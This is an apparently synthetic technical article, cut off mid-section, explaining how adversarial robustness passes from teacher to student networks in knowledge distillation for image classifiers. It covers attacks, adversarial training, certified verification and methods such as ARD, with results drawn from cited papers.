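# How adversarial robustness passes from teacher to student in knowledge distillation, and what can be verified

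## What are distillation, adversarial robustness and certification?

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger trained network, the teacher. Engineers use it where the larger network would run too slowly or use too many resources. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of mobile devices with limited power and web servers without graphics processors. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) adds self-driving cars and small medical devices. One teacher that Goldblum and colleagues used has twenty times as many parameters as its student and performs seventy times as many multiply-and-add operations.

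Someone can often make an image classifier change its answer by altering an image's pixels very slightly in a deliberately chosen way. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such alterations. A small network used in a car or a medical device, where a wrong answer can do harm, should be robust as well as accurate. A student that matches its teacher on ordinary images may not be robust.

### Confidences, temperature and the distillation loss

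The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into confidences, which are positive and add up to one:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the confidences without changing their order. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give confidences of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 at T = 1, but 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19 at T = 5. As the temperature rises further, all N confidences approach 1/N.

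Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced temperature into distillation because much of what a teacher has learned is contained in its very small confidences. A teacher may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 these probabilities may be reversed. These differences are useful information about which digits resemble each other, but numbers so close to zero have almost no effect on training. Raising the temperature of both the teacher and the student makes them large enough to affect it. The student then trains on the teacher's softened confidences, called soft labels, instead of the single correct class.

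Training also needs a measure of how far the student's confidences are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of confidences are identical and positive otherwise. If the teacher gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085. Swapping the two networks gives about 0.092, so the order matters.

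The standard distillation loss combines this term with the true label. In the notation of Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, it is, for an image x of true class y:

(1 − α) · CE(student(x), y) + α · T² · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x))

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the student's confidence in the true class. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the label. The gradients from the soft labels shrink in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² keeps a change of temperature from also shifting the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues compute the label term at temperature 1 and got their best results when they gave it a much smaller weight than the teacher term. Goldblum and colleagues write the label term at the raised temperature and in most experiments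 set α = 1, which removes it. Both terms use only unperturbed images, unlike the adversarial distillation losses in later sections.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on ordinary images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the student's training images, so its only information about 3s came from the small confidences that the teacher assigned to that digit on images of other digits. After they corrected one bias parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

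### Perturbation balls, radii and datasets

A perturbation ball defines which changes to an image count as small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as a valid image in the ball that the network puts in a different class. The network is robust at such an x if the ball contains no adversarial examples.

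The radius is a convention, and it varies with the dataset. Four datasets carry nearly all the evidence on robust distillation:

| Dataset | Content | Common radii |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Greyscale images of clothing, 10 classes | 4/255 to 20/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs, 10 classes | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs, 100 classes | 8/255 |

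The fractions come from the 256 brightness levels of a stored image, so a radius of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Classifiers can tolerate much larger changes on MNIST because its images are close to pure black and white. However, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that no classifier can withstand an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5, because the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey. Lamb and colleagues used the Fashion-MNIST range to test networks that they had trained at 8/255.

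CIFAR-100 is by far the hardest of the four. When Goldblum and colleagues attacked a large, adversarially trained network, it still classified 45.75% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 28.36% on CIFAR-100. Percentages from different datasets or radii are therefore not comparable.

### Attacks

Nobody can test every image in a perturbation ball, so attacks use the network's gradients to search for one that the network misclassifies. The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made standard. It works as follows.

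1. Start at the original image or at a random point in its ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the ball, by resetting any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check the predicted class.

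If a pixel starts at 0.50, the radius ε is 0.1 and the step size is 0.03, three upward steps bring the pixel to 0.59. A fourth would bring it to 0.62, so the projection returns it to 0.60. A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack has to be stated because the number depends on it. Mądry and colleagues tested the same MNIST network at radius 0.3 with three versions of PGD. Its robust accuracy was 93.2% with 40 steps from a single starting point, 90.4% with 40 steps from each of 20 starting points, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

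PGD can fail even with many steps. Croce and Hein trace its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it pushes the top confidence so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. In one published CIFAR-10 model, they found that the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD's estimate of the model's robustness far more accurate.

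Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, also has full access to the network, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries its outputs. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but two models, and by more than 10% for 13 of them. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

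### Adversarial training

The most successful empirical defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues state this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in the ball of loss(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimization is ordinary training of the network's parameters θ on the images PGD finds. Every training step therefore includes an attack, which makes the method slow.

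The gain from adversarial training is large. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% under the one-step attack. With adversarial training, the same architecture classified 95.6% correctly under that attack. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

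*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed a widely used variant called TRADES. Its loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed versions of the same image. A tuning parameter sets the balance between the two terms.

Adversarial training requires more network capacity than ordinary training, which is a drawback for small students. The boundary between two classes must separate whole balls around the data points rather than single points, so it needs a more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. Those networks were tiny (the smallest had layers of 2 and 4 filters), so the result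 does not carry over directly to a typical student. But it explains why one might train a large robust network first and then try to pass on its robustness.

### Failed attacks and proofs

A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, because anyone can check the adversarial example, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, since a different attack might succeed. For example, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed high-temperature distillation itself as a defense, and it withstood the attack used at the time. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the protection came from masked gradients, the same kind of fault that made the PGD result above misleading, and later attacks broke it.

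A verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every image in the ball. If the lower bound on the true class's logit exceeds the upper bound on every other class's logit, the ball contains no adversarial example. The simplest way to get such bounds is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network layer by layer.

Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5], the difference is smallest at 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and largest at 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. After the ReLU, the output lies in [0, 0.3] for every pair of inputs in the two ranges.

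Such bounds are always safe but often too wide. For example, a second neuron, ReLU(x₂ − x₁), has an output in [0, 0.1] by the same reasoning. If the next layer adds the two outputs, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The true maximum is 0.3, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. Interval arithmetic therefore cannot prove that the sum never exceeds 0.35, even though this is true. The slack tends to build up over many layers, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that the bounds become tight for networks trained using them.

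Linear relaxation bounds each neuron's activation between two linear functions of its input, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons that intervals discard. The verifier CROWN uses this method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Mixed-integer programming adds a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU is active, so a solver can analyze a small enough network exactly.

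A complete verifier always reaches the exact answer if given enough time, while an incomplete one stops at approximate bounds. The exact problem is NP-hard, and a complete verifier's running time can grow exponentially with network size. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reported that complete and other tight methods could handle networks only up to the size used for CIFAR-10. Melis and colleagues have since gone somewhat beyond that limit by running a complete verifier on networks for TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

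Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct class everywhere in the ball. The true share of robustly classified images lies between certified accuracy and robust accuracy, which can be nearly equal or far apart. Melis and colleagues report both cases on MNIST at radius 0.1. Their adversarially trained teacher scored 98.97% under AutoAttack, but its certified accuracy was approximately zero because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. A student with the same architecture, trained partly on interval bounds, scored 98.55% under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of 98.53%. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, since its certified accuracy was measured on ten images with a time limit and reflects how hard the network is to verify, not the discovery of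 adversarial examples.

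## Does a student trained only on clean images inherit its teacher's robustness?

A student trained only on clean images can inherit most of its teacher's robustness or almost none of it, depending on the teacher, the dataset and how much weight the loss gives to the true label. Distilling on clean images is much faster than adversarial training. Goldblum and colleagues took 41 hours to train a small network adversarially on CIFAR-10, but about 5 hours to distill an already trained teacher into the same architecture on clean images. If clean-image distillation preserved robustness, engineers could run adversarial training once, for the teacher, and then quickly produce many robust students.

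### Defensive distillation and its refutation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* introduced defensive distillation, an early attempt to get robustness from distillation without a robust teacher. The method uses two networks of the same size. The teacher trains on the true labels at a high temperature T, and the student trains on the teacher's soft labels at the same temperature. The finished student then runs at temperature 1. The soft labels were meant to smooth the student's outputs around each image, so that small changes to the pixels would have less effect.

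In the first tests, defensive distillation appeared to work well against an attack that changes a limited number of pixels to make the model assign an image to a chosen wrong class. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients it relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

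Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the gradients had shrunk for a reason that has little to do with robustness. A student that trains at T = 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. Logits of 500, 200 and 0 give the same confidences at T = 100 as logits of 5, 2 and 0 give at T = 1. If the student then runs at T = 1, logits of 500, 200 and 0 are no longer scaled down, so the second class gets a confidence of about 10⁻¹³⁰ and the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein later found the same fault in another network. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one.

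Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack simply by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient and slightly changing how the attack chooses pixels. The repaired attack made the distilled network assign 96.4% of MNIST images to the chosen wrong class, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on a network trained without distillation, although they warn that they had tuned it for distilled networks.

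A few weeks later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested, with or without distillation. For the attack that limits the largest change to any pixel, distillation raised the average change needed from 0.16 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10, where the higher figure is still under six of the 256 brightness levels. Raising the distillation temperature from T = 1 to T = 100 had cut the older attack's success on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%, but temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the adversarial examples that the new attack found. Adversarial examples made against an ordinary network, without using the distilled network's gradients, also fooled the distilled network.

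Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The defence still fails, because stronger attacks always succeeded.

### What a robust teacher passes on

Defensive distillation gave the student no robust teacher to imitate, but Goldblum and colleagues tested students that had one. They distilled several teachers on clean images, with no true-label term in the loss (α = 1), and attacked the students with 20 steps of PGD at radius 8/255. Most of the students were MobileNetV2 networks, which have 2.3 million parameters. The teachers were ResNet18 networks, with 11.2 million parameters, and WideResNets, with 46.2 million.

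| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 0.0% | ResNet18 | 94.92% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 44.46% | ResNet18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
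| WideResNet, adversarial training | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training (CIFAR-100) | 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% | 1.30% |

All rows except the last are for CIFAR-10. The results for the non-robust teacher's students confirm the conclusion about defensive distillation. The adversarially trained ResNet18 passed on 86% of its robust accuracy to a student a fifth of its size that was trained only on clean images. The two WideResNets were more robust than the ResNet18 but passed on only 12% and 38% of their robust accuracy.

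The CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret because the student largely failed to learn the task. It classified only 25.54% of clean images correctly, compared with 59.9% for its teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the true label a weight of 5%, the student's clean accuracy rose to 75.94%, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.02%.

### The cost of the true label

The same trade appears on CIFAR-10. Goldblum and colleagues distilled the adversarially trained ResNet18 into MobileNetV2 with different values of α:

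| Weight of the soft labels (α) | Weight of the true label | Student's robust accuracy | Student's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 38.21% | 76.86% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 28.36% | 82.93% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.65% | 91.58% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 7.96% | 92.34% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 7.54% | 92.33% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.73% | 92.14% |

Giving the true label a weight of 1% lowered the student's robust accuracy by ten points, and a weight of 5% removed three quarters of its inherited robustness. Temperature had a much smaller effect. Robust accuracy was 35.44% at a temperature of 1 and stayed between 38.2% and 38.7% at every value tested from 10 to 100.

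This sensitivity to α is a problem in practice because engineers usually include the true label to improve accuracy, as Hinton and colleagues recommended for ordinary distillation. Engineers who do this with a robust teacher may lose the robustness without noticing, because clean accuracy improves.

### Why two papers reached opposite conclusions

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that distillation on clean images can preserve much of a teacher's robustness. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) conclude in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that standard distillation fails to preserve it. On CIFAR-10, their MobileNetV2 student scored 5.97% at radius 8/255, while its TRADES WideResNet teacher scored 56.68%.

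The choice of α probably explains most of the disagreement. Shao and colleagues gave the soft labels and the true label equal weight, which corresponds to α = 0.5. At that value, Goldblum and colleagues' own student reached only 2.73% robust accuracy, even with the ResNet18 teacher that transfers well. The two groups also tested nearly the same pairing. Both trained a MobileNetV2 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) from a TRADES WideResNet with 84.92% clean accuracy, probably the same published network. The student's robust accuracy was 21.69% with α = 1 and 5.97% with α = 0.5, while its clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 92.56%. The experiments may also have differed in other ways, such as temperature.

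The choice of teacher explains much of the remaining difference between the two papers' results. Goldblum and colleagues got their best results with the ResNet18 teacher, and Shao and colleagues did not test that kind of teacher on CIFAR-10.

Even at α = 0.5, the CIFAR-10 student inherited some robustness, which testing at a single radius can miss. At a radius of 1/255, the student scored 42.74%, while a MobileNetV2 without a teacher scored 7.43%. At 4/255, the student scored 12.55% and the model without a teacher scored zero.

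On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Shao and colleagues found almost no transfer. They distilled an adversarially trained ResNet50 into a ResNet18 and attacked both at a radius of 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. The teacher scored 59.4% and the student 1.5%. A ResNet18 trained without a teacher scored 2.0%, so the robust teacher brought no benefit at this radius. A vision transformer, a different kind of network, scored 24.6% with only ordinary training, but its student scored 2.9%. All these runs used α = 0.5, so they do not show whether a student could inherit robustness on ImageNet from soft labels alone.

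### Later tests with stronger attacks

Goldblum and colleagues measured clean-image transfer mainly with PGD, which can overestimate robustness. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack. They distilled an adversarially trained ResNet18 into another ResNet18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, matching the logits directly. The teacher's robust accuracy was 41.5% and the student's was 30.4%, so the student kept 73%, compared with 90% in Goldblum and colleagues' ResNet18 pair. The difference may be due to the stronger attacks, or to the different loss and teacher. In either case, the student inherited real robustness, unlike students trained with defensive distillation.

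*MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports a much worse result from soft labels. The student, a WideResNet of the same depth and width as Goldblum and colleagues' teachers, learned from a robust teacher on clean CIFAR-10 images. It scored 0.21% under 100 steps of PGD and zero under AutoAttack. A smaller WideResNet also scored zero under AutoAttack, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Awais and colleagues list a soft-label weight of 0.95 for their experiments, and Goldblum and colleagues had already found that most of the robustness disappeared at that weight.

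### Why agreement on the training images is not enough

The distillation loss compares the two networks only at the training images, so it does not constrain them anywhere else, including in the perturbation balls around those images.

A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an input is a single number x, and a network computes one score, predicting class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The training points are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the two networks compute:

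teacher(x) = x

student(x) = x + 3 sin(2πx)

The sine is zero at every whole number, so the student matches the teacher exactly at all four training points and the distillation loss is zero. But at x = 1 the teacher's slope is 1, while the student's is 1 + 6π, or about 20. If an attacker moves x from 1 to 0.9, the teacher's score falls to 0.9 and its prediction stays at class A, but the student's score falls to −0.86 and its prediction changes to class B.

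Shao and colleagues make this argument for networks in general. Even if a student matches its teacher exactly on every training image, the loss does not constrain the derivative of the difference between them, so their outputs can diverge as soon as the input changes. The problem is worse for images than the example suggests, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and an attacker can change them in any combination.

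The argument proves that matching the teacher on the training images cannot guarantee robustness. A student may still be robust, and the ResNet18's students show that training sometimes produces a function that is also flat between those images. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

Measurements by Shao and colleagues suggest that ordinary distillation partly matches the student's input gradient, the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels, to the teacher's. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average distance from the teacher's gradient was 4.10 for a MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher and 1.96 for the distilled one. Yet the distilled student had the lowest cross-entropy on clean images of all the students they compared, so its good fit on those images did not reveal the remaining gradient mismatch. Their remedy, input gradient alignment, adds the difference in gradients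 to the loss, and a later section examines what it can guarantee.

Training on more points helps the student, as expected if the gaps between points are the problem. Goldblum and colleagues normally trained with random flips and crops of each image, which show the student how the teacher responds to more inputs. Without them, the student's robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 32.05%. But adding adversarial examples made against the teacher to the normal training raised it only from 38.21% to 38.33%, probably because an attack on the teacher isn't designed to find inputs where the student responds differently from the teacher. Adversarially robust distillation (ARD), described in the next section, attacks the student instead.

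### Why a weaker teacher can pass on more

Seguin and colleagues offer the best available explanation for the ResNet18's success. They saved their teacher at different stages of adversarial training and distilled each version. Teachers trained for up to 100 epochs passed on their robustness well. Those trained for longer were still highly robust but could not pass it on.

The difference lay in the logit gap, the distance between a network's highest and second-highest logits. Late in adversarial training, the gaps grew large on the training images but stayed small on the test images. The teacher had overfitted and become very confident about images it had seen many times. The teacher remained robust on new images, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the training images, and those now contained little information beyond the correct answer.

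In another experiment, Seguin and colleagues kept the teacher's highest logit for each training image and shuffled the other nine among the remaining classes. The student's robust accuracy was still about 13%. They then corrected the teacher's mistakes, which affected 19.6% of the training images, by swapping the logits of the wrongly predicted class and the true class. The new student classified 92.1% of clean images correctly, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.1%. Nearly all the robustness that survived the shuffling had therefore come from images the teacher got wrong, because its errors show which classes a robust network confuses.

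This also suggests why a small weight on the true label harms robustness so much, since the label term pushes the student to correct the same mistakes. The WideResNet results fit this explanation. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet reached 92.49% clean accuracy, eight points above its teacher, but had low robustness, as expected of a student that learned from nearly perfect labels. A WideResNet has four times as many parameters as a ResNet18 and can fit the training images more closely, so its soft labels may have contained fewer informative errors. This link is an inference, because Seguin and colleagues worked only with ResNet18 networks.

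MobileNetV2 may also fail partly because it is too small to imitate a WideResNet, but size cannot be the whole cause. In Seguin and colleagues' experiment, the student and teacher had the same architecture, and transfer still failed when the teacher trained for too long. Lee and Chung (2026) argue in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* that overconfident teachers also cause problems when the student trains on attacked images.

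### Matching internal features as well as outputs

Awais and colleagues trained a student on clean images to match its teacher's internal responses as well as its soft labels. A convolutional network processes an image through many channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. At the end of every block of layers, they recorded each channel's strongest response to the image and trained the student to match how strong the teacher's channels were relative to one another. They also used mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in random proportions.

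With the full method, the WideResNet student scored 56.65% under PGD and 53.93% under AutoAttack, up from 0.21% with soft labels alone, even though it was trained on no adversarial examples. Matching the channels alone gave 48.38% under PGD. Removing only mixup lowered the full method's score to 49.53%, which is further evidence that matching the teacher's behaviour between the training images helps the student.

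A student that copies its teacher's features still needs that teacher to be robust. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports a test in which students matched a teacher's features on clean images while also training for certified robustness. Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one markedly lowered the students' certified accuracy, to below what the same training achieved without distillation.

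Feature matching works poorly for very small students. Awais and colleagues distilled a robust WideResNet into smaller versions of itself and compared each student with an adversarially trained network of the same size, measuring accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. A student with 47% of the teacher's parameters scored 48.09%, slightly above the 47.55% from adversarial training. At 12% of the teacher's size, the student scored 36.95% and the adversarially trained network 48.11%. At 0.2%, the student scored 1.15% and the adversarially trained network 38.85%.

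## How do adversarial distillation methods work, and how robust are their students?

Adversarial distillation attacks the student at every training step and trains it to match its teacher on the attacked images. Distillation on clean images does not train the student on the other images in the perturbation ball around each one, so adversarial distillation searches each ball for an image on which the student does badly. Goldblum and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that this search makes training as slow as ordinary adversarial training.

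Every method has to settle which loss the attack tries to raise, whether the teacher's confidences come from the clean image or the attacked one, and what takes the place of the true label. Later papers mostly use three methods as baselines. Goldblum and colleagues introduced adversarially robust distillation (ARD) in 2019, Zi and colleagues introduced robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD) in 2021, and Huang and colleagues introduced adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD) in 2023. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, summarise their losses as follows:

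| Method | What the attack raises | Teacher's input | Student's target on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Cross-entropy between the student's output and the true label | Clean image | Teacher's confidences on the clean image |
| RSLAD | KL divergence between the teacher's output on the clean image and the student's on the attacked image | Clean image | Teacher's confidences on the clean image |
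| AdaAD | KL divergence between the two networks' outputs on the same attacked image | Attacked image | Teacher's confidences on the attacked image |

### The loss and training step of ARD

For a clean image x with true class y and an attacked version x′, ARD's loss is:

α · T² · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x′)) + (1 − α) · CE(student(x), y)

It differs from the standard distillation loss only in the first term, where the student receives x′ instead of x. Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, and set α = 1 unless they state otherwise. One training step works as follows.

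1. Take a batch of clean images and compute the teacher's softened confidences on them.
2. For each image, start at a random point in the ball of radius 8/255 and run 10 steps of PGD against the student, with a step size of 2/255, to raise the cross-entropy with the true label.
3. Compute the loss from the student's output on the attacked image and the teacher's output on the clean one.
4. Update the student's parameters by gradient descent, leaving the teacher fixed.

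The teacher never processes an attacked image, so engineers can store its outputs before training starts. This saves time and memory when the teacher is much larger than the student.

ARD can make students robust even when their teachers pass on little robustness through clean images. With a TRADES WideResNet as teacher, a MobileNetV2 student had 21.69% robust accuracy after distillation on clean images and 50.42% after ARD. A MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues trained adversarially without a teacher had 46.90%. On CIFAR-100, the ARD student's robust accuracy was 27.64%, close to its teacher's 28.36%, while adversarial training alone gave 22.80%.

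The true label also does much less harm in ARD. The CIFAR-100 student was trained with α = 0.93, a value that left no robustness when distilling on clean images. On CIFAR-10, giving the label a weight of 5% lowered robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.28% and raised clean accuracy from 82.63% to 84.70%. In clean-image distillation, the same weight removed three quarters of the inherited robustness. The label probably does less harm in ARD because the first term of ARD's loss directly penalises any loss of robustness.

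These scores come from 20-step PGD. The TRADES WideResNet's student fell only to 49.98% with 1,000 steps, and 100 random restarts gave 50.30%. Goldblum and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed, and later reruns of ARD with AutoAttack give lower figures.

A faster version, Fast-ARD, trains on each batch several times in a row. A single backward pass supplies the gradients for both the attack and the student's parameters, so the attack adds almost no time. Training took about 5 hours instead of 41, and the student's robust accuracy was 37.07%, compared with 23.13% for the equivalent fast version of adversarial training.

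### ARD as adversarial training with soft labels

With α = 1, ARD is adversarial training in which the teacher's confidences replace the true label. Write p for the teacher's confidences on the clean image and q for the student's on the attacked one. The KL divergence then splits into two sums:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The first sum does not depend on the student, so it has no effect on training. The second, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy between the student's output and the soft label p. If p were 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, this would be the loss that Mądry and colleagues use in adversarial training.

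The gradient shows what changing the label does. At temperature 1, log qⱼ = zⱼ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ), where zⱼ is the student's logit for class j. Since the teacher's confidences add up to one, the cross-entropy equals:

−Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the student's logit zᵢ is qᵢ − pᵢ, the student's confidence minus the teacher's. At temperature T the derivative is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, and multiplying the loss by T² makes it T(qᵢ − pᵢ). These formulas require the teacher to come first in the KL divergence, as in Lee and Chung's notation. Goldblum and colleagues write the student first.

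Suppose the first of three classes is correct. The teacher's confidences on the clean image are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attack has pushed the student's to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1:

| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, clean image | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student, attacked image | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with soft labels | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gradient with the true label | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

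Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so training on either label raises the logit of class 1 and lowers that of class 2. The true label raises the logit of class 1 twice as much as the teacher's label does. It also lowers the logit of class 3, where the student's probability already matches the teacher's.

Once the student's confidences on the attacked image match the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the soft-label gradient is zero and the student stops changing. The true-label gradient at that point is −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and it never reaches zero because a softmax confidence never reaches 1. Adversarial training on true labels therefore keeps making the network more confident on its training images, while a teacher with moderate confidences limits how confident the student becomes.

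If ARD is a form of adversarial training, it should produce some robustness even when the teacher has none. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with an ordinarily trained ResNet18, which scored 0% under PGD. Its MobileNetV2 student scored 44.61% after ARD. The same kind of student scored 50.22% when its teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet18, so most of the student's robustness came from the attack used in training, and the robust teacher added about six points. Adversarial training on true labels, without a teacher, gave 46.90%, slightly more than ARD with the non-robust teacher.

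### How a student can be more robust than its teacher

The 50.22% student learned from an adversarially trained ResNet18 that scored only 44.46% itself. The student can outscore its teacher because ARD trains it to give the teacher's clean-image answer everywhere in the ball, even where the teacher fails to. If an attack changed the teacher's own confidences from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the student's target would still be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

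Goldblum and colleagues also distilled networks into fresh copies of the same architecture, so no gain could come from a better student design. The ResNet18 copy scored 51.21%, nearly seven points above its teacher, while the MobileNetV2 copy scored 47.95%, one point above its own.

However, the ResNet18 was probably a weak teacher for its size. It classified 76.54% of clean images correctly, while the much smaller MobileNetV2 reached 80.50% with the same kind of training and was also more robust. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarially trained ResNet18 that scored 82.50% on clean images and 51.53% under 20 steps of PGD, making it as robust as the student that Goldblum and colleagues distilled from their ResNet18. The gain over the same student without a teacher is a fairer measure of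 what ARD adds, and for MobileNetV2 it is 3.3 points. With the stronger TRADES WideResNet as teacher, the student stayed six points below its teacher.

### What RSLAD and AdaAD change

RSLAD removes the true label from both the attack and the loss. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, give its loss, written here with the teacher first:

α · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x′)) + (1 − α) · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x))

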